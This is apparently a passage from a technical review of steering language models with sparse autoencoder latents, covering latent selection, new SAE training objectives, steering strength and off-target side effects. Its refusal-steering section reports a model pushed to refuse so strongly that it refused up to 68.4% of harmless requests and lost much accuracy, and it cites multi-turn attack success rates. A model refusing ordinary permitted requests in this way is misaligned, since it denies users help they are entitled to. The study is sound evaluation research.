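An SAE often splits one concept across several narrower latents, so amplifying one of them may use only part of what the SAE has learned about the concept. Liu and colleagues improve a family of methods that steer with hundreds of latents at once. These methods score every latent by how differently it behaves on two contrasting sets of text, such as toxic and harmless sentences. They then add up the decoder directions of the $k$ highest-scoring latents, weighted by their average activations.

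When Liu and colleagues raised the number of latents, $k$, from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell. They suspected that the scores miss useful latents, because when a concept is split across several latents, one can score highly while another with a similar effect scores low.

Their method, neighbour-integrated selection, works as follows:

1. Take the $2k$ highest-scoring latents as a pool.
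2. Select the highest-scoring latent, together with a few latents from the pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity with it.
3. Continue down the ranking in the same way until there are $k$ latents.
4. Multiply each neighbour's weight by its cosine similarity with the closest core latent, so that a neighbour with a similarity of 0.2 keeps a fifth of its weight.

Liu and colleagues added this to four existing scoring methods and tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B in three tasks: making the model answer from a supplied text rather than from what it learned in training, making reviews more positive, and avoiding toxic text. Success improved in all 24 combinations of method, model and task. The gains were mostly small, ranging from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points with a median of about 1.2, and 17 of them were significant at a lenient threshold ($p < 0.1$). On the larger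 Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 results improved.

The largest gain was in avoiding toxic text with Llama-2-7B, where any non-toxic output counts as a success, even if it is meaningless. The model produced meaningless text at larger values of $k$, so Liu and colleagues used 100 latents in this case. Adding neighbours hardly changed the fluency score.

It is less clear that the method works by recombining concepts that were split across latents. Liu and colleagues list the neighbours of five latents, with labels from Neuronpedia. A latent for anger has a related neighbour, for profanity, but their cosine similarity is only 0.20. A latent for medical test results has a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a similarity of 0.44. Either the labels are wrong or similar directions often belong to unrelated concepts.

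The ablation of the reweighting step is weak evidence, because a table labelled as toxicity results for Gemma-2-2B repeats baseline numbers that the main results give for Llama-2-7B on a different task.

Liu and colleagues also tried difference in means, which doesn't use an SAE. It scored 60.3% with Gemma-2-2B on the task of trusting the supplied text, while the best SAE method scored 60.1%. The best SAE method scored higher in the other five combinations of model and task.

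### Training on downstream effects

All these methods accept the latents that ordinary training produces. An alternative is to train the SAE on what its reconstruction does to the output. In 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which do this. During training, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces the residual stream $x$, and the rest of the model runs on it. In its basic form, the loss is

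$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's original next-token distribution and $p(\hat{x})$ the one it gives with the reconstruction. An error that makes no difference to the output costs nothing, so the SAE has no reason to spend latents on it. The disadvantage is that every training step has to compute gradients through all the later layers.

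Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, pass information about the output backwards one layer at a time instead. They first train the latents at every layer to predict the residual stream at the next layer. Then they fine-tune in reverse order. The last layer's latents learn to reproduce the model's output distribution. The latents one layer earlier learn to predict the last layer's latents, and so on back to the first layer. For layer $t$, the loss is

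$$\mathcal{L}_t = \big\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \big\rVert^2$$

Here $z^{(t+1)}$ is the vector of latent activations that the next layer's encoder computes from the real stream, and $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$ is what the same encoder computes from the stream that layer $t$'s latents predict. Fine-tuning the layers in order from first to last gave weaker steering in all eight models tested.

These experiments help test whether ordinary latents have weak effects because SAE training rewards only reconstruction. Kaneko and colleagues set the most active latents to zero and measured how much further the output moved from the original, in KL divergence. The average increase over the eight models was 0.11 for TopK SAEs, 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs and 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse learning, which suggests that the training objective matters. But the test covers only the most active latents, which in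 ordinary SAEs are often not the most influential. Part of the difference may therefore arise because training on downstream effects makes activity a better guide to influence, without making latents in general more influential.

### Steering at a matched output shift

To compare steering methods fairly, Kaneko and colleagues adjusted the strength of each until it changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token. They steered towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, and chose all settings using data separate from the test data.

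Sparse-to-sparse learning gave a consistent but moderate improvement. It did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and significantly better than all seven alternatives in 12. The ranking stayed the same at divergences of 0.01 and 0.10. On sentiment, ordinary SAEs shifted the probability that a classifier called the text positive by an average of 0.14, compared with 0.17 for end-to-end SAEs and 0.19 for sparse-to-sparse learning.

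The truthfulness results are harder to interpret because Kaneko and colleagues give no unit. They report that sparse-to-sparse learning improved accuracy by 0.550 on Gemma-2-2B. If this is a fraction, steering made a small model answer an extra 55% of the questions correctly, which is hard to believe. If it means percentage points, the gain is less than one of the 163 test questions.

The experiment also doesn't test individual latents. Kaneko and colleagues take the difference between all the latents' average activations on two sets of examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations at every layer. Because the decoder is linear, this moves the stream by

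$$\sum_i \big(\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-}\big)\, d_i = \bar{\hat{x}}^{+} - \bar{\hat{x}}^{-}$$

where the bars are averages over the positive and negative examples. If an ordinary SAE reconstructs well, this is nearly the same vector as difference in means, which needs no SAE at all. The results are therefore evidence that the new objective gives a better set of directions as a whole, and a user who amplifies one latent may see a smaller benefit or none.

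The steered model also runs on decoded latents at every layer, with no error term. With sparse-to-sparse learning in GPT-2 Large, this raised perplexity by 6.8% before any steering. Kaneko and colleagues compare each method's steered model with its own unsteered model, which is already impaired, so their comparison leaves out this damage.

### What the methods cost and where they were tested

The training times per latent in the table are Kaneko and colleagues' times for Gemma-2-2B on one GPU, divided by its roughly 960,000 latents. By the same calculation, an ordinary SAE takes about 0.03 seconds per latent.

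| Method | What goes in | Cost | Labelled text | Test on new material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | A neutral prompt | One steered forward pass per latent | None for ranking | New instructions, but steering scores decided which subset to keep |
| Supervised labelling | Tagged posts | Up to about half an hour per latent, including 400 steered replies | Users' tags | One layer and four forums |
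| Neighbour-integrated selection | Two contrasting sets of text | A search for similar directions, with no extra model runs | Which set each text belongs to | New texts for sentiment and toxicity |
| End-to-end SAE | Ordinary text | About 0.19 seconds of training per latent | Only for steering | Separate test data for sentiment and truthfulness |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Ordinary text | About 0.05 seconds of training per latent | Only for steering | Separate test data for sentiment and truthfulness |

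Ranking latents by token confidence takes little compute, but Wang and colleagues also had to measure how well the latents steered before choosing a subset. This took 15 to 23 hours for each SAE's 100 latents, or roughly 9 to 14 minutes per latent.

Testing a method on new texts and instructions doesn't test it on new concepts. The two methods that pick individual latents also choose which concepts to keep, so their scores don't measure how often an SAE has a usable latent for a concept the user chooses. The methods in the last three rows steered towards goals fixed in advance, but each study had only two or three goals, and each goal needed its own labelled examples.

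## Strength, side effects and labels that misdescribe the effect

A user steering with a latent has to choose a strength and needs to know what else will change. In October 2024, Anthropic published the first systematic measurements of how steering strength changes a latent's effect and what side effects it has. Its researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 latents from the model's largest SAE, all related to social bias or political ideology, at nine factors between −20 and 20.

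Two of the tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, measured general ability. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and PubMedQA covers biomedical research. The others were BBQ, which measures nine kinds of social bias, and sets of multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The researchers ran every latent through every test, which let them look for effects they wouldn't expect from the labels.

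### The usable range

MMLU accuracy was highest at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 latents. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes the range on PubMedQA as "mostly shared". The researchers tested only nine factors, so the edges of the range are approximate, and they chose the tested span of −20 to 20 arbitrarily.

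If these factors are multiples of a latent's highest recorded activation, as in the paper by Templeton and colleagues, then clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum put it well outside the usable range and probably made the model lose some of its general knowledge.

A weak push may raise the promoted words' logits too little to change the text, and later layers may partly cancel it. Strong pushes fail for a different reason. Suppose $d$ has length one and is roughly perpendicular to the stream vector $x$. Each later layer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so adding $\alpha d$ shrinks everything that was already there by the factor

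$$\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert x + \alpha d \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\alpha / \lVert x \rVert)^2}}$$

Adding a steering vector a tenth as long as the residual stream vector leaves the original content at 99.5% of its strength. A steering vector of equal length leaves 71%, and one five times as long leaves 20%, so the later layers receive little besides the steering vector. Because the same vector is added at every position, whatever the model has just written, it also encourages repetition. For example, Arad and colleagues amplified the "primary" latent until the model wrote "school" over and over.

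### On-target and off-target effects

Within the usable range, Anthropic found some large effects that matched the labels and others that did not. The table shows how the model's choices changed as the factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Label of the latent | Anti-abortion choices | Anti-immigration choices |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion stance | +50 | +21.6 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |
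| Awareness of discrimination | not given | −25 |
| Immigration | not given | +3.9 |

Anthropic writes these changes with a per cent sign, but they are percentage points. Steering with the left-wing latent reduced anti-immigration choices from 25% to nearly 0, which Anthropic calls a 25% decrease. The relative decrease is nearly 100%.

The anti-abortion latent moved answers about immigration more than five times as much as the immigration latent did, although it does not appear to be active on text about immigration. Three other latents had larger effects on those answers, according to Anthropic's own figures, but a caption describes this effect as the largest. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in American political writing, so the latent may push the model towards conservative views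 in general. If so, the label is too narrow. Testing the latent on taxes or gun control would help to show whether the effect follows this pattern or is merely diffuse.

Steering with the political neutrality latent raised the share of anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic counts as neutral. A model answering at random would also score about 50%, though the MMLU results make general confusion unlikely at these steering strengths.

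As in the earlier demonstration with the nurse, amplifying a latent for awareness of gender bias made the model more biased. It raised the BBQ score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias by 13%, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether these percentages are relative changes or points on BBQ's scale. The latent's label identifies a topic but doesn't indicate which way the latent will move answers about it.

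Broad effects can also be useful. Amplifying a latent for neutrality and impartiality, or one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower bias on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. Compared with no steering, a factor of 5 on the multiple-perspectives latent lowered the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%, but the overall score by only about 3%. Accuracy on BBQ did not fall with this latent, but may have fallen slightly with the neutrality latent. These are the two best results among 29 latents, and Anthropic noticed them only after running the tests, so they need confirmation on new questions.

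Anthropic acknowledges other limits of the study. It covered only 29 latents out of millions, and multiple-choice tests measure only a narrow part of what a model does. The researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which adds noise and makes small changes, such as the immigration latent's 3.9 points, hard to interpret. They did not compare latents with random directions. In a small additional experiment, they used written prompts instead of steering to change the model's political answers and found comparable on-target and off-target effects, so off-target effects may not be specific to latents.

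### What stronger refusal costs

Other latents may have almost no usable range. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates from this set to an activation of 12 on 250 test prompts and kept the latent that raised refusals most consistently.

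In early trials, the model's answers mostly didn't start to change until the clamp exceeded 10, so the main experiments used clamps of 10 and 12. The last column of the table shows results for the unsteered model with a system prompt advising it to consider safety before responding.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
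| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy on school maths problems | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

A rise in refusals of harmless requests is to be expected, but the loss of accuracy is surprising because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing a benchmark question. It gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so at a clamp of 12 the model had lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

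To find out whether the loss of accuracy was specific to refusal, they amplified a latent for Western philosophy. This could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal latent did, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from amplifying a latent so strongly, not from a special link between refusal and knowledge. They didn't test random directions, so adding any vector of the same length might have done as much harm.

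The SAE was fairly small, with 24,576 latents, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger one might allow more precise steering. A trial on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a similar side effect. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 60% to 80%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

As one remedy, they propose steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. This would protect ordinary questions from the damage but would not make the steering itself more precise.

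### Side effects that accuracy hides

Accuracy can stay stable while many answers change, because improvements and errors cancel out. *CorrSteer* (2025), which steers Gemma-2-2B with latents chosen by correlation, counts the two separately. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one variant of the method made about ten answers worse and about ten better, so accuracy hardly moved. Anthropic's usable range is based on accuracy, so changes of this kind could occur within it.

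Counting spoiled answers also allows a fairer comparison with other methods. On MMLU, the strongest variant of CorrSteer spoiled 182 answers and improved 697. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, about three times as many, and a larger share of those changes were harmful.

In free text, steering can cause more off-target changes than on-target ones. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found this in a model that writes radiology reports, using a language model to judge whether each change fit the latent's label. About 35% of cases showed no visible change, and 27% showed both on-target and off-target changes. Success depended heavily on the latent and the report, but latents with strong on-target effects when amplified mostly had strong on-target effects when suppressed too (a rank correlation of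 0.90 over 67 latents).

### One latent, two voices

Even an on-target effect may hold only at some steering strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a label by steering one latent at one typical strength. In their own experiments, they varied the strength, steered with several latents together, and compared the results with random directions. Many of their prompts were introspective questions, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", which small chatbots tend to answer with a narrow vocabulary.

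One latent in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most often began with the model denying that it had thoughts or emotions. Amplifying the latent produced fewer disclaimers, so the label did not describe the latent's causal effect. The coefficients in the table multiply a vector of length one, while residual stream vectors have an average length of about 1,600.

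| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

At a steering strength of 500, the model began to talk like a philosopher, pondering "the nature of thought". But only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words, compared with 89 without steering. A few answers show the new voice clearly, but most of the others mix it with broken text.

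A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Suppressing it with a coefficient of −200 raised the share of answers that mainly use "we" from 6% to 100%, while the variety of words stayed at 98% of normal. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, so most answers must have combined "we" with a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the collective voice as replacing it. The latent evidently affects how the model refers to itself, an effect missing from its label.

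The Qwen latent's label similarly misdescribes the effect of amplifying it. When a language model labelled the latent from steered answers instead, it described contemplation "applied indiscriminately to any topic", which is much closer to the actual effect.

It is unclear how many latents switch in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 Qwen latents most specific to introspective answers and found no further convincing case. The screen was very unlikely to find one, because Qwen's text is already repetitive at the steering strengths that change its voice. They haven't run the screen on the other models, which stay fluent over a wider range of strengths.

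Automatic checks can score broken text as a successful intervention. A standard detector of repeated words found no faults in the Qwen answers at 500, because the model repeated whole phrases rather than single words. Measuring how predictable the text is to the unsteered model works even worse, because it favors repeated phrases, which are easy to predict, over fluent text in an unexpected voice. Arad and colleagues chose their steering factors partly by perplexity, which has this weakness, although their cap on how often the listed words may appear reduces the problem.

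### Suppressing three latents together

Suppressing a single latent may not reveal its role if other latents can compensate, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three at once, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder and the cosmos". Suppressing any one of them with a coefficient of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at this coefficient sometimes produced text that kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes, under a title like "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the model can do without any one of these latents but needs at least some of them to write meaningful content.

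Steering with three vectors together also moves the residual stream further than steering with one. Three perpendicular unit vectors would sum to a vector of length $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. These three overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, and suppressing them together at −500 is comparable in size to suppressing one at about −955. The next table therefore compares changes of roughly equal size.

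| What was pushed in Qwen | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| The three latents | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy latent alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |

The random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, as much as the philosophy latent did. The other sets of three latents also damaged the text, and one made 54% of answers degenerate into word loops or fragments. The three latents that produced the placeholders therefore do a particular kind of damage, but not necessarily the most. The placeholders can't be explained by the size of the disturbance alone.

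The evidence that the latents work as a group is weaker in the other two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, three latents together broke 21% of answers to practical prompts, while one latent at matched strength broke 12.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random directions of similar length broke none.

In Gemma, steering with three latents together at a coefficient of 200 broke 58% of such answers, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same length. One latent at 200 broke none, but that push is much shorter. At 400, a push slightly longer than the joint one, it broke 39%. Much of the group's advantage therefore comes from the longer push. Latents broke more answers than random directions in all three models.

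The claim that the three latents are jointly necessary also goes beyond the experiment, because suppressing latents this strongly is different from ablating them. The philosophy latent's average activation was only about 12 higher in introspective answers than in practical ones, yet the intervention subtracted 500 in its direction. A recipe probably activates these latents very little, so setting them to zero would hardly change the stream. The experiment shows only that the model can't write normally after a large push against all three directions. To test whether writing a recipe depends on the latents, a researcher would have to ablate all three together, removing only their natural activations.

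### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every latent at many strengths, in combinations and against random controls would be a lot of work. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether properties of a latent that can be measured without steering predict how cleanly it will steer, using 300 latents in each of four models.

Duan steered each latent by adding its decoder direction once, with $\alpha = 1$, at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. The first measure, stability, uses cosine similarity to compare the change in the logits on each passage with the average change. Hoang and colleagues' consistency measure is similar, but compares the changes on different passages with each other. One version of stability ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, and a signed version counts opposite shifts against the latent.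 The second measure, collateral, is the average number of latents in a later layer's SAE that change by more than 0.05. Duan uses either the raw count or the count divided by the average size of the change in the logits.

The predictors include:

- crowding, which is how similar the latent's decoder direction is to those of its nearest neighbours
- the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors
- how often it is active, and which other latents are active with it
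- how strongly its direction would change the logits by the direct route

One reason to expect these to work is that a small push changes a later latent by roughly $\alpha$ times the dot product of the steered latent's decoder direction and the direction to which the later latent is most sensitive. A decoder direction that overlaps with many others is therefore likely to disturb many later latents.

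Duan fitted a regression on some of the latents and used it to predict the values for the rest. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Signed stability | Collateral count | Best single predictor | Benefit on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding | Stability and collateral |
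| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on logits for collateral, crowding for stability | Stability only |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector | Slightly less collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on logits for collateral, length of the decoder vector for stability | Collateral only |

A latent's activation frequency was a poor predictor on its own. In the three smaller models, its correlations with these two measures were never above 0.14. The radiology experiments also found no significant link between a latent's activation frequency and its off-target effects.

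The last column comes from a more practical test, in which Duan ranked unseen latents by predicted cleanness and steered with the top and bottom groups on new passages. In Llama, the top group caused about a quarter less collateral per unit of effect than the bottom group. In Gemma, it caused only 4% less. In GPT-2 small, stability was 0.61 for the top group and 0.54 for the bottom group, but the top group's advantage over randomly chosen latents was less than half that difference. Each group had only 25 to 32 latents.

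The general procedure transferred to every model, but no single predictor did. Results also varied between SAEs for the same model. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs with ones four times as large, the predictors still beat the baselines, but the benefit on new text became less reliable and appeared in stability instead of collateral.

The pushes were also much smaller than those in most steering. Duan added a vector of length one at layer 12 of the base Gemma-2-2B, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured residual stream vectors with an average length of 772 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned model. The predictors rest on a linear argument that suits a push this small but may fail at strengths that visibly change the text. In GPT-2 small, even doubling the push weakened the benefit for collateral.

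Collateral differs somewhat from off-target effects. Many of a latent's intended effects require changing later latents, and a change in a later latent may not affect any answer. Predicting which latents will lower MMLU accuracy or shift opinions on immigration would be a more useful test.

Another approach is to examine which later latents a given latent feeds into. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that two latents can be active on the same prompt while only one affects the output, because they connect to different later latents. Showing a language model these connections modestly improved its predictions of which of several latents would have a steering effect on a particular prompt.

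For a short list of latents, testing each one is still better than predicting its side effects. Duan's regression needs measured side effects from latents in the same SAE, so a user must first steer with a few hundred of them. With a dozen candidates, it takes less work to steer with all of them, at the intended strength and on tasks that matter to the user. Prediction could save work in an SAE with 16,000 latents, where 300 is less than 2% of the total, but correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 are only high enough to narrow the list of candidates. Duan compared the predictors with frequency and activation strength, but not with a quick trial of a few steered passages per latent. Such a trial measures side effects directly and might rank latents better with little extra work.
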